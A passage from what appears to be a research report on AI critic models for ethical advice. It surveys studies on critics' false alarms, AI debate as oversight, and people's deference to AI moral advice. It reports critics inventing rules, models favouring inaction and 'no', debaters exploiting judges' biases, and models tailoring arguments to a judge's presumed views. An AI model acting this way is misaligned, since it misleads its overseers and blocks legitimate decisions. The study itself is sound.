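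But the manager would be relying on the answer as advice, which normally implies that the adviser considered both sides and found the stated reason stronger. When the conclusion came first, the adviser may have found the reason only by searching for support, and nobody may have weighed it against her letter.

The stated reason is also a poor guide to what the assistant will recommend in the next case. The students who read about Chip and Tyrone stuck to whichever principle they had endorsed first, but an assistant that starts a new conversation has no earlier answer to be consistent with. If a shared room would cost the home more for the next lonely resident, the assistant may recommend a single room and give peace and quiet as the reason.

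Most importantly, the false reason misleads the people who have to respond to the decision. If Mrs. Dunn's daughter hears that her mother is moving for the sake of company, she may offer to visit more often, which won't help if the home needs the money. If she hears the reason is cost, she can ask to see the figures or offer to pay the difference.

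## When the critic reports a flaw that is not there

Critics make mistakes too. CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, and a moral critic may likewise report flaws that an answer doesn't have.

### Four kinds of false alarm

Some false alarms rest on an invented fact or rule. A critic might write that the home's policy requires a relative's signature before any move, although Mrs. Dunn's file contains no such policy. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) has a category for the same mistake in programming, where a model adds a requirement nobody stated and then rejects correct code for violating it.

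A critic may also report that an answer omits something it includes. For example, it might report that the assistant ignored how Mrs. Dunn would settle in, even though the answer tells staff to introduce the two women and hang her photographs before she moves.

Other false alarms present a trivial point as serious. The answer doesn't say who should hang the photographs, but a critic that calls this a grave failure of care exaggerates its importance. Instructions can encourage such complaints. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) warns that a model told to name three flaws in its own answer may name three matters of style, so a critic needs permission to report no flaws.

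Finally, a critic may present a value disagreement as an error. For example, the corrected answer deals openly with the letter, Mrs. Dunn's capacity and the cost, but still recommends the move if she proves unable to decide. A critic that lists "fails to respect her autonomy" as a flaw in this answer is weighing the same facts differently.

A reviewer can resolve the complaints about the policy, the settling in and the photographs by searching the file, rereading the answer, or asking whether the argument would change. For code, a reviewer can check the written requirements. If a model rejects a correct program for being slow, and the requirements don't mention speed, the model is wrong. Programmers also disagree about values, such as whether speed matters more than readability, but a program that crashes has failed regardless of who is right.

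The complaint about autonomy can't be tested the way the crash can. The critic and a reader could agree on every line of the file and still disagree about the answer. Their dispute is about what should count as a good answer, so more checking won't expose this kind of false alarm.

### Why false alarms matter when errors are rare

Suppose an assistant writes 100 answers, and 10 of them contain a serious error. A critic catches 7 of the 10 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. It has raised 25 flags, and the share that are right is:

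7 ÷ (7 + 18) = 28%

The critic raises more than twice as many false alarms as correct ones, even though it catches 70% of the flawed answers and wrongly flags only 20% of the sound ones. This happens because there are nine times as many sound answers as flawed ones.

A stricter critic might catch 5 of the 10 errors and wrongly flag 2 of the 90 sound answers, so 71% of its 7 flags would be right. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the reviewer spends about 36 minutes per real error with the first critic and 14 minutes with the stricter one. But the stricter critic misses two more errors. Moving a woman out of her room against her written wishes may well do more harm than a morning of unnecessary checking, so the stricter critic isn't necessarily better.

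False alarms also become a larger share of the flags as the assistant improves. If only 20 answers in 1,000 contained a serious error, the first critic would catch 14 of them and flag 196 sound answers, so fewer than 7% of its flags would be right.

Real systems face the same trade-off. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations, some of which rested on a flawed premise. Across 400 matched pairs, the models caught 49.45% of the flawed requests and objected to 0.55% of the clean ones. If 10 of 100 answers contained errors, about 91% of a critic's flags would be correct at these rates, but it would miss about half the errors. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tested models on inputs that included images, found that models that detect more errors can raise more false alarms.

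The same calculation applies to the stepwise method that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes. If a tenth of the notes had an omission, about half of the method's flags would be right. The share would fall to about 11% at the higher false-alarm rate the method had on notes from commercial scribes, assuming it still caught as many omissions.

### What scientists found when they checked AI reviews

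Nobody has measured these rates for moral critics, but researchers have measured them for AI systems that review scientific papers. Like ethical advice, a paper comes with no complete list of its flaws, and experts disagree about which flaws matter.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from Nature Communications. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists counted a criticism as correct if the problem was in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They also picked the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

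| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false claims than the best human reviewer of each paper, but more of their criticisms were worthwhile. This is encouraging for critic models in general, though even a small share of false claims can leave many critiques with at least one. The AI reviewers made about four criticisms per paper, and if GPT-5.2's mistakes fell at random, about 45% of critiques of that length would contain a false claim.

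The scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two of them independently judged the same 908 criticisms, and the published figures imply that both called a criticism wrong only about 36 times, while only one of them did about 129 times. They agreed even less about importance, giving the same rating on a three-level scale 60% of the time. So experts can't measure very precisely how often a critic presents trivial points as serious, and moral reviewers would probably find it harder still.

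The scientists' comments also show which false alarms are common. In 100 of their 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, they criticized demands that were too harsh, beyond the paper's scope or out of line with the field's norms. In another 37, they said an AI reviewer had claimed something was missing when it was in the paper.

One of the harsh demands shows that an objection that seems exaggerated can partly reflect a disagreement about values. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep them internal. Someone who thinks physicists should share more could agree with the objection. A moral critic might similarly object that the home has no ethics committee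 to approve room changes. Homes don't normally have one, but whether that practice is good enough is a moral question.

Newer models aren't always more accurate. Kim, Yoon and colleagues built an automated version of their test, in which an AI model judges the criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 and its predecessor raised about as many of the good points that human reviewers had made, but a smaller share of the newer model's criticisms met all three standards (71%, down from 75%). GPT-5.4 met the standards more often than GPT-5.2 (94%, up from 89%) but raised fewer of the human reviewers' good points (27%, down from 32%).

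*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track of the AI conference AAAI in 2026. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points. People chose whether to respond, so these opinions may not be typical.

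Some invented criticisms are easy to identify. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the text of papers without the figures, and every model criticized figures anyway. One wrote that a paper's Figure 8 lacked clear axis labels. Such comments were rare, with fewer than one per 20 papers, but this count includes only inventions that researchers could catch without reading the paper.

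Other apparent inventions are real flaws missing from an answer key. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), an AI criticized papers, and researchers examined 100 of its criticisms that matched nothing in their answer key. They judged 40 valid but more specific than the key, and another 27 plausible but missing from it. Only 13 were plainly wrong, including some with made-up numbers. The researchers were judging their own system, so these figures may be generous. Still, a moral critic scored against one ethicist's list would probably look less accurate than it is.

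### Critics that lean toward doing nothing

A critic's false alarms waste reviewers' time, and if they consistently favor one kind of decision, they could also push reviewers toward it. Language models may have such a slant, because several studies have found that they favor inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some questions pitted self-interest against helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of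 the time when it meant doing nothing.

The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. The gap between "yes" and "no" was 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points in models and 4.6 points in people. This bias could make a critic more likely to clear an answer when asked whether it contains a serious error, and more likely to condemn the same answer when asked whether it is sound.

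Chatbot training may partly cause these biases. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the version without that training did not. A critic built on a chatbot could therefore have them too.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) complicates the finding about "no." In 1.35 million trials with ten leading models, Huang found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position on the page. But several of the newest models favored one verdict even though they looked unbiased when the question was simply reversed. Huang also found that models' judgments were easier to separate from the answer format when the models answered in free text. A critic that writes out its objections may therefore be more reliable than one that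 answers yes or no.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the preference for inaction with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to do it unless the driver objects. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering would answer yes to asking and no to objecting. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so it favors inaction rather than either outcome.

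Eight models chose inaction in both versions 6% to 55% of the time, averaging 30%. Five others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, did so 6% to 25% of the time. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers chose scenarios on which AI models playing five kinds of moral philosopher disagreed. In a random sample from the full pool, the eight models averaged 17%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite preference, choosing action in both versions 23% of the time and inaction in both 6% of the time.

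A critic with this preference would probably over-report the risks of acting. If the assistant recommended moving Mrs. Dunn, the critic would list the disorientation, the strange room and the people nobody consulted. If the assistant recommended leaving her where she is, the critic might not mention her months of withdrawal or the night nurse the home can't afford. This is an inference, since both studies had models choose between options, not criticize advice.

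In this case, the slant could look like good judgment, because the critic would be right to object to the move. A developer could check for it by changing what happens if nobody acts. In the new version, staff have already booked the move for Friday, and the assistant recommends canceling it. The letter is as good a reason to cancel the move as it was not to move her. A critic that now finds fault with canceling is probably objecting to change itself.

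Asking a model to reconsider may make the problem worse. When Lee and colleagues had the eight models argue against their own first answer before answering again, the average rate of choosing inaction in both versions rose from 30% to 40%. Having them state a moral principle first lowered it to 21%, though the rate of choosing action in both versions rose from 6% to 11%. The results varied by model, and stating a principle made one small Llama model much more likely to choose inaction. Developers should test any such instruction on the model they plan to use.

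### Requiring a quotation

The simplest remedy for invented claims is to make the critic quote its evidence and have software check that the quoted words appear in the file. A critic that made up the policy about relatives' signatures could not quote it from the file.

A quotation from a paper can't show that something is missing from the rest of it. In the study of AI reviewers, the instructions required supporting quotations, but Claude Opus 4.5 still wrongly reported that a paper on air quality in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. It quoted a genuine sentence about how the authors calculated pollution levels, but the paper described the correction elsewhere, in a passage of about eight lines.

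A critic can still support part of a claim about an omission by quoting the file. Mrs. Dunn's letter, for example, proves that there was something to mention. The critic then has to check the whole answer to show that it doesn't mention the letter, and report what it looked for so that the reviewer can repeat the search. Searching a four-paragraph answer takes a minute. The claim that the file contains no capacity assessment takes longer to confirm, because the file is long and the assessment might have another name.

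Quotations also do little about exaggeration or value disagreements. A critic can accurately quote the recommendation to move Mrs. Dunn and still be wrong to call it an error.

### Using a second model as a filter

A second model could check each of the critic's flags before the reviewer sees it. Suppose the critic raises 18 false flags and 7 correct ones, and the second model removes 12 of the false flags and one of the correct ones. The reviewer then sees 12 flags, half of them correct.

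It is unclear whether current models can filter this well. In the study of AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with scientists about whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. But the published figures imply that the scientists marked about 89% of those criticisms correct, so a filter that approved everything would have agreed with them about as often while removing no false criticisms. Instead of agreement, developers should measure how many false criticisms a filter removes and how many true ones.

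The AAAI system checked each draft review for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, but respondents still rated its reviews as more prone to technical errors than human reviews. They saw only reviews that had been checked, so the check may have removed many false claims and missed others.

A filter with access to the file seems most useful when the critic invents a fact or misses something the answer already says, because the second model can search for the policy or find the passage about settling in. It is less useful for value disagreements, since a second model that also puts autonomy first would confirm the complaint about the corrected answer.

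### Requiring several critics to agree

Developers could also run three critics and show reviewers only the flags that several of them raise. The benefit depends on whether the critics make the same mistakes. The following figures assume that each critic catches 7 of the 10 errors and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 sound answers.

| Rule for showing a flag | Errors caught | Sound answers flagged | Flags that are right |
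|---|---|---|---|
| One critic raises it | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| Two of three raise it, and their mistakes are independent | 7.8 | 9.4 | 46% |
| All three raise it, and their mistakes are independent | 3.4 | 0.7 | 83% |
| All three raise it, and their mistakes are identical | 7 | 18 | 28% |

When three critics agree that an answer is flawed, their agreement is strong evidence if their mistakes are independent, because they would rarely all misjudge a sound answer by chance. But if they all make the same mistakes, the second and third critics add no evidence. For example, three critics biased toward inaction could all object to moving a resident who has asked to move.

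Real critics fall between these extremes, and AI reviewers repeat one another. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of the pairs from two AI models, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. Some of this overlap must come from models finding the same real problems, so it doesn't show how often they share mistakes.

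Requiring agreement also discards good points. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had said, but 82% of these were correct, compared with 84% of those that matched. If only one critic noticed Mrs. Dunn's letter, a rule requiring two would hide the most important claim in the critique.

If developers use several critics, each should write its critique without seeing the others'. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 contested posts from the Reddit forum about personal conflicts. The models agreed at once in 53% to 66% of cases, depending on the pair, and discussion brought them to agreement in most of the rest. But GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on only 3% of all the posts when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on less than 1% when paired with Gemini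 2.0 Flash, while those models changed theirs on 28% and 41%. Agreement reached through discussion may show only which model is less likely to change its verdict.

The models' initial verdicts also differed. GPT-4.1 cleared the person who wrote the post in about four fifths of cases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about half. The result of a majority vote on a moral question therefore depends partly on which models the developer picked.

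Disagreement between independent critics can be more informative. If they all mention Mrs. Dunn's letter and the night nurse's salary but disagree about the corrected answer, they are probably weighing the same facts differently, and the critique should be phrased as a question for the manager. If they all object, the developer still has to ask whether a fair-minded reader who cared more about the other thirty residents would have to correct the answer. If not, the critics' agreement shows only that they share a preference.

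## How reviewers respond to a moral critique

Even a well-filtered critique will contain both right and wrong claims. The care-home manager should accept the claim about Mrs. Dunn's letter and reject one about a policy that doesn't exist. Experiments show that people often change their moral judgments when an AI system advises or contradicts them, but it is much less clear that they do so in the right cases.

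### Advice with and without reasons

A critique works as intended if its reasons change the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who gives way merely because the critic objected is deferring, and an unsound critique can then succeed as easily as a sound one. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies in Britain to distinguish persuasion from deference. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning that it would sell for $300 online.

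In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI system, but the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to their answers.

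In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. For some of them, the chatbot began by giving useless answers. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. These participants rated the chatbot far lower than the others did, but its advice on the dilemma influenced both groups about equally. Across all conditions, answers changed by an average of 18.5 points.

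This is a problem if a critic raises false alarms, because a manager who has caught it inventing a policy might give its next claim as much weight as before. But participants had only three exchanges with the chatbot before the test, and a reviewer who works with the same critic for months may learn to be more careful.

The third study varied the reasons. All 663 participants received selfish advice, which came in three versions:

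- The first gave sensible reasons, such as the uses the seller might have for another $100.
- The second gave a bare recommendation and then neutrally restated the dilemma, to match the length of the first.
- The third gave absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favored the sale.

The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option. Adding sensible reasons did not move them significantly further, although the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. To explain the whole pattern, they propose that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it unless something looks obviously wrong.

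That check would stop the squirrels but probably not a typical false alarm. A rule that a relative must sign before any room change sounds like something a care home would have.

The finding about sensible reasons may not apply to every kind of critique. The restated dilemma included both prices, so readers could easily supply the obvious reason. A claim that Mrs. Dunn signed a letter, by contrast, may give the manager a new fact. Deference seems a greater danger when a critique contains only a judgment, such as that the recommendation is disrespectful.

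Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found much the same with a more extreme dilemma, whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Their 1,269 participants first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser. The table gives the share who then judged it right to push.

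| Advice | ChatGPT, with argument | ChatGPT, no argument | Moral adviser, with argument | Moral adviser, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push him | 70% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Don't push him | 27% | 23% | 18% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, while removing the argument made no significant difference in any column. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. Participants who followed advice attributed to ChatGPT also rated it as more plausible than did those who followed the same advice attributed to a moral adviser. The researchers think this higher rating may be a justification people came up with afterward.

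The advice came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, but its age matters little because the study tested how people react to a given text. The choice of dilemma matters more, because people who find a question impossible may be glad to let somebody else answer it, while a manager with a file to consult is better able to answer it themselves.

One smaller experiment points the other way. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people in Russia answer moral dilemmas, most of them after hearing other answers that went against common opinion. Some heard these answers from a recorded robotic voice they believed was an AI system. Participants conformed much more when the voice added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning than when it gave only an answer. They conformed slightly more still when the answers came from six people secretly working for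 the researchers.

This result is hard to weigh because the paper describes its main measure confusingly. It treats closeness to a control group's answers as conformity, although the control group heard no advice and the AI system's answers were supposed to contradict theirs. The two larger studies are better evidence. On balance, adding good reasons to a verdict seems to make it less persuasive than one would hope, and the verdict alone persuades people a good deal.

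### When a model contradicts the reviewer

In most of these experiments, people received the advice before taking a position, or some time after answering. A critique of an answer is more confrontational if the reviewer has just approved that answer. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested direct challenges on 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan.

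Participants rated on a six-point scale whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five in two trolley cases, one that involved diverting the trolley with a switch and one that involved pushing a man off a footbridge. An experimenter then reminded them of each answer and played a video of ChatGPT arguing against it from five perspectives. After reading the counterargument aloud, 32% of participants reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case.

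People who had found a case difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment. Low confidence in the first answer also predicted reversal, but only in the switch case. General trust in AI and previous use of chatbots did not predict reversal in either case. A developer can't assume that reviewers who distrust AI will resist an unsound critique. Reviewers who are unsure about a case may be the most easily swayed.

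A reversal does not show that the person's judgment improved. ChatGPT argued against whatever the participant had said, so people who approved of the sacrifice and people who disapproved read opposite arguments. If one person from each group changed their mind, the two would have swapped positions.

When there is a right answer, a critic like this can do harm. Suppose 100 reviewers judge the advice about Mrs. Dunn, and 70 correctly reject it. The critic argues against each reviewer's verdict, and 30% of each group give way. Of the 70 who were right, 21 are now wrong, and of the 30 who were wrong, 9 are now right:

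70 − 21 + 9 = 58

If 70 of 100 reviewers first judge a case correctly, and a critic leads 30% of both the correct and the incorrect reviewers to switch answers, accuracy falls from 70% to 58%. If only 30 had been right at first, the same critic would have raised accuracy to 42%. Switching at equal rates moves any group toward an even split, even if the critique has nothing to do with the merits of the case. A useful critic has to change the minds of people who are wrong more often than those of people who are right, and the total number of changed minds doesn't show whether it does.

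Tamura and colleagues also had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, so some of the reversals may have been ordinary second thoughts. But some changes may persist. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot with similar instructions to push low ratings of an act's immorality up and high ones down.

The same adviser can sway people's moral judgments first one way and then the other. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American military cadets spent three months working with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After they chose, the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. Thirty cadets changed their answer. The adviser then recommended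 minimizing civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice. The robot and the human had about the same influence.

The cadets' explanations changed with the advice. The share who cited the total number of deaths fell from 49% after the first recommendation to 22% after the second, while the share who cited protecting civilians rose from 33% to 57%. Hardly any said they were just following the adviser. Perhaps each recommendation drew their attention to a consideration they sincerely accepted, or perhaps some changed their answers first and found the reason later.

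All the cadets heard the recommendations in the same order, and most had leaned toward protecting civilians from the start, so the experiment can't show that people always follow the last recommendation they hear. But it does suggest a risk for disagreements about values. If the manager reads on Monday that the corrected answer gives too little weight to Mrs. Dunn's wishes, and on Tuesday that thirty other residents need a night nurse, the decision may depend on which day the manager makes it. The paper recommends presenting competing values together.

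### One critic or two opposed ones

Researchers who study AI oversight have compared two ways of presenting an argument to a judge. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and can attack each other's cases. Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and consultancy with human judges who knew little about the subject. Each question paired a true statement with a false one about one of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

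Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Consultants argued for the false statement in half of the sessions, so judges who simply believed them would have been right about half the time.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had 92 judges and the consultancy group had 80, and with groups of that size, the final gap of 9 points could easily be chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence, but more than two in five of its judges still chose the false statement after reading a debate in which the other side defended the true one.

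*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler remedy for deference. In the study, 192 people answered four questions each about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model they could consult was usually but not always right. Each participant made a guess, discussed the question with the model and answered again. Before the discussion, half also read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers.

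These arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer. The discussion raised the odds participants gave that answer about fivefold when they hadn't read the arguments, and about threefold when they had. However, their accuracy did not clearly improve. It was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the model alone scored 75%. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong. But participants who read them gave less accurate probabilities overall.

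People who defer less to a source in general will reject more of its correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones, so the benefit depends on how reliable the source is. In this experiment, people would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. But in the earlier example of 100 answers, only 28% of the critic's flags were right, so always accepting them would be a poor strategy. With a critic like that, a reviewer who reads the case for the answer as well as the case against it should reject more of the false alarms.

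All of these questions had factual answers, so the researchers could count how many judges were right. A moral critique can also raise factual questions, such as whether the file contains a capacity assessment, but value disagreements don't have factual answers.

### Debating moral questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on subjective questions. They began with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which four models gave stable answers. They then asked each model which side it would like to defend, and described the judge to it as someone likely to disagree with its view. If a model had put duty ahead of retribution, for example, they would tell it that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice.

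The models frequently switched to the side the judge was supposed to favor, but rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. A reviewer would find this form of sycophancy hard to notice because it produces a confident argument, not a compliment. If a critic's input shows that the manager is anxious about money, the critic might similarly choose the objections the manager would most like to hear.

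The judge in these debates was Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompted to be objective. It chose the same side of a given dilemma about 85% of the time, regardless of which models debated or how they argued, so its prior view seems to have mattered more than the debate. Models won more often when they defended their own view, but another AI judge rated their arguments clearer and more relevant when they argued against it. A well-written critique may therefore not be the most persuasive one, and neither good writing nor persuasiveness shows that a critique is right.

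Because the dilemmas had no answer key, Carro and colleagues couldn't say whether debate led to better moral judgments. Human judges might also behave differently from a small AI model. However, the finding about the models' choice of side doesn't depend on the judge, and telling the critic nothing about the reviewer is a simple remedy.

### Arguments that sound better than they are

If debate reliably favored the truth, a debater's style would matter little. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a preregistered experiment (they published their hypotheses and methods in advance). AI debaters argued about who committed the crime in four detective stories, with one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose between the two suspects, with a small bonus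 for a correct answer.

In most of the debates, one side exploited a known bias in human judgment by writing at greater length, using empty jargon, committing logical fallacies or building its case around information that readers had read early on. These techniques shifted verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the experiment can't show which works best.

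The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. But a critic trained on reviewers' ratings goes through a similar selection, since training rewards whatever style persuades the reviewers.

Only 30% of participants could say which side had used such a technique. Those who could were less likely to believe that side, choosing it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This comparison doesn't prove that spotting the technique protected them, because people who already distrusted an argument may have been quicker to call it biased.

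Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This may be only because physical evidence happens to solve these particular stories. Still, the result is consistent with the argument for critiques that direct the reviewer to a document. A manager who reads Mrs. Dunn's letter in the file no longer has to judge how convincing the critic sounds.

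Judges also did better when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% correct) than when it spoke second (41%). However, each story had a fixed speaking order, and that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The two stories where it spoke first may have been easier to solve. In the moral debates with an AI judge, by contrast, the second speaker had the advantage when it could answer what the first had said.

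### Choosing the wording, order and number of critiques

Since a bare verdict can sway people as much as a reasoned one, a critic should probably not give a verdict. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule for scientific publishing in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*. They argue that the person who criticizes a paper should not also recommend accepting or rejecting it, and that someone else should check whether the evidence supports a criticism before it can affect the decision. Their paper reports no experiment, but its argument fits what Landes and colleagues found.

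For the advice about Mrs. Dunn, the difference might look like this:

A critique with a verdict might read, "The recommendation disregards Mrs. Dunn's autonomy and should be rejected." A critique without one might read, "Mrs. Dunn signed a letter fourteen months ago asking to stay in her own room. The letter is in her file, and the answer doesn't mention it. Does the argument for the move still hold?"

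The second version can still mislead if the critic has misread the letter, but it gives the manager something to check. It is also short and free of jargon, so the manager is less likely to be persuaded by its style. A developer could enforce this format by limiting each claim to one fact, its location in the file and the step in the argument that it affects.

A gentle tone probably does no harm. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 217 university students discuss in small groups how to program a self-driving car for emergencies. In some groups, GPT-5 secretly posed as a student and was either supportive or contrarian. Compared with students in groups without AI, those with a supportive AI made more claims that gave reasons and acknowledged limits, and those with a contrarian AI raised a modestly wider range of moral concerns. Neither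 AI had much effect on final decisions, which depended mainly on each student's initial position.

This result also shows that AI participation doesn't always change people's minds. The students were talking to each other and to the model, and they may have treated it as one more opinion because they didn't know what it was. A reviewer who reads a critique alone has no one else to discuss it with. The study supports using a polite critic that asks questions, but it doesn't show that politeness helps anyone recognize an error.

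Reviewers should record a verdict and their confidence in it before they see the critique. This lets a developer see who changed their verdict, in which direction and after which claim. It also identifies uncertain reviewers, whose cases could go to a second person. It won't necessarily make reviewers more resistant to the critique, since a third of Tamura and colleagues' participants gave way even after committing to a verdict. Reviewers' confidence after reading the arguments may also be useful. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, 61% of all judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 74% of those made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

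The number of critiques a reviewer should see depends on the claim. One critique with a quotation is enough for a missing letter or an unsupported diagnosis. Adding an opponent who argues that the letter is unimportant could make a plain omission look like a matter of opinion. For a value disagreement, reviewers should see more than one critique, because they may adopt whichever weighting they read. For the corrected answer about the night nurse, they should see two short statements side by side, one arguing for Mrs. Dunn's wishes and one for the other residents. The critics should write these at the same time so that neither can reply to the other, and half of the reviewers should see them in the opposite order.

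Adding reviewers may help more than adding critics. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate votes of several human judges, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question afterward added nothing. Discussion could be harmful among AI judges. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than one in the minority with a wrong answer corrected it. Human reviewers should therefore vote before any discussion, and a developer who replaces them with copies of one model can't expect the same benefit.

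On a value disagreement, a majority among reviewers shows only a shared preference, just as it does among critics.

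## Whether reviewers lose the skill that the critic supports

Most of the experiments on advice and debate followed people through only a few decisions. A care-home manager who reviews advice with a critic every week for two years may change in ways that such experiments can't detect.

### Three long-run effects

The manager may stop opening the file because the critic will go through it, but could still search it well if the critic were unavailable.

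Or the manager may lose the ability to search, so that they read Mrs. Dunn's whole file carefully and still don't notice that it contains no assessment of her capacity. This is moral deskilling, in which a person loses the ability to notice and weigh moral considerations because they don't practice it.

The manager may also adopt the critic's moral outlook. After reading hundreds of critiques that prioritize residents' autonomy, the manager may start to prioritize it too, without getting any worse at finding a missing letter.

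| Effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Searching less | Reviewers open fewer documents when they expect a critique, and search normally again when they know none is coming |
| Losing the ability | After months with a critic, reviewers who are trying hard find fewer known errors in new cases than they did at the start, while similar reviewers who never had a critic do not decline |
| Sharing the outlook | On value disagreements, reviewers' verdicts move toward those of their critic, and critics with opposite leanings move them in opposite directions |

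Reviewers who score lower without the critic have not necessarily lost ability, because people who are used to having help may not try as hard without it. A test that counts the errors they find would also not detect a change in their outlook.

### Practice and attention

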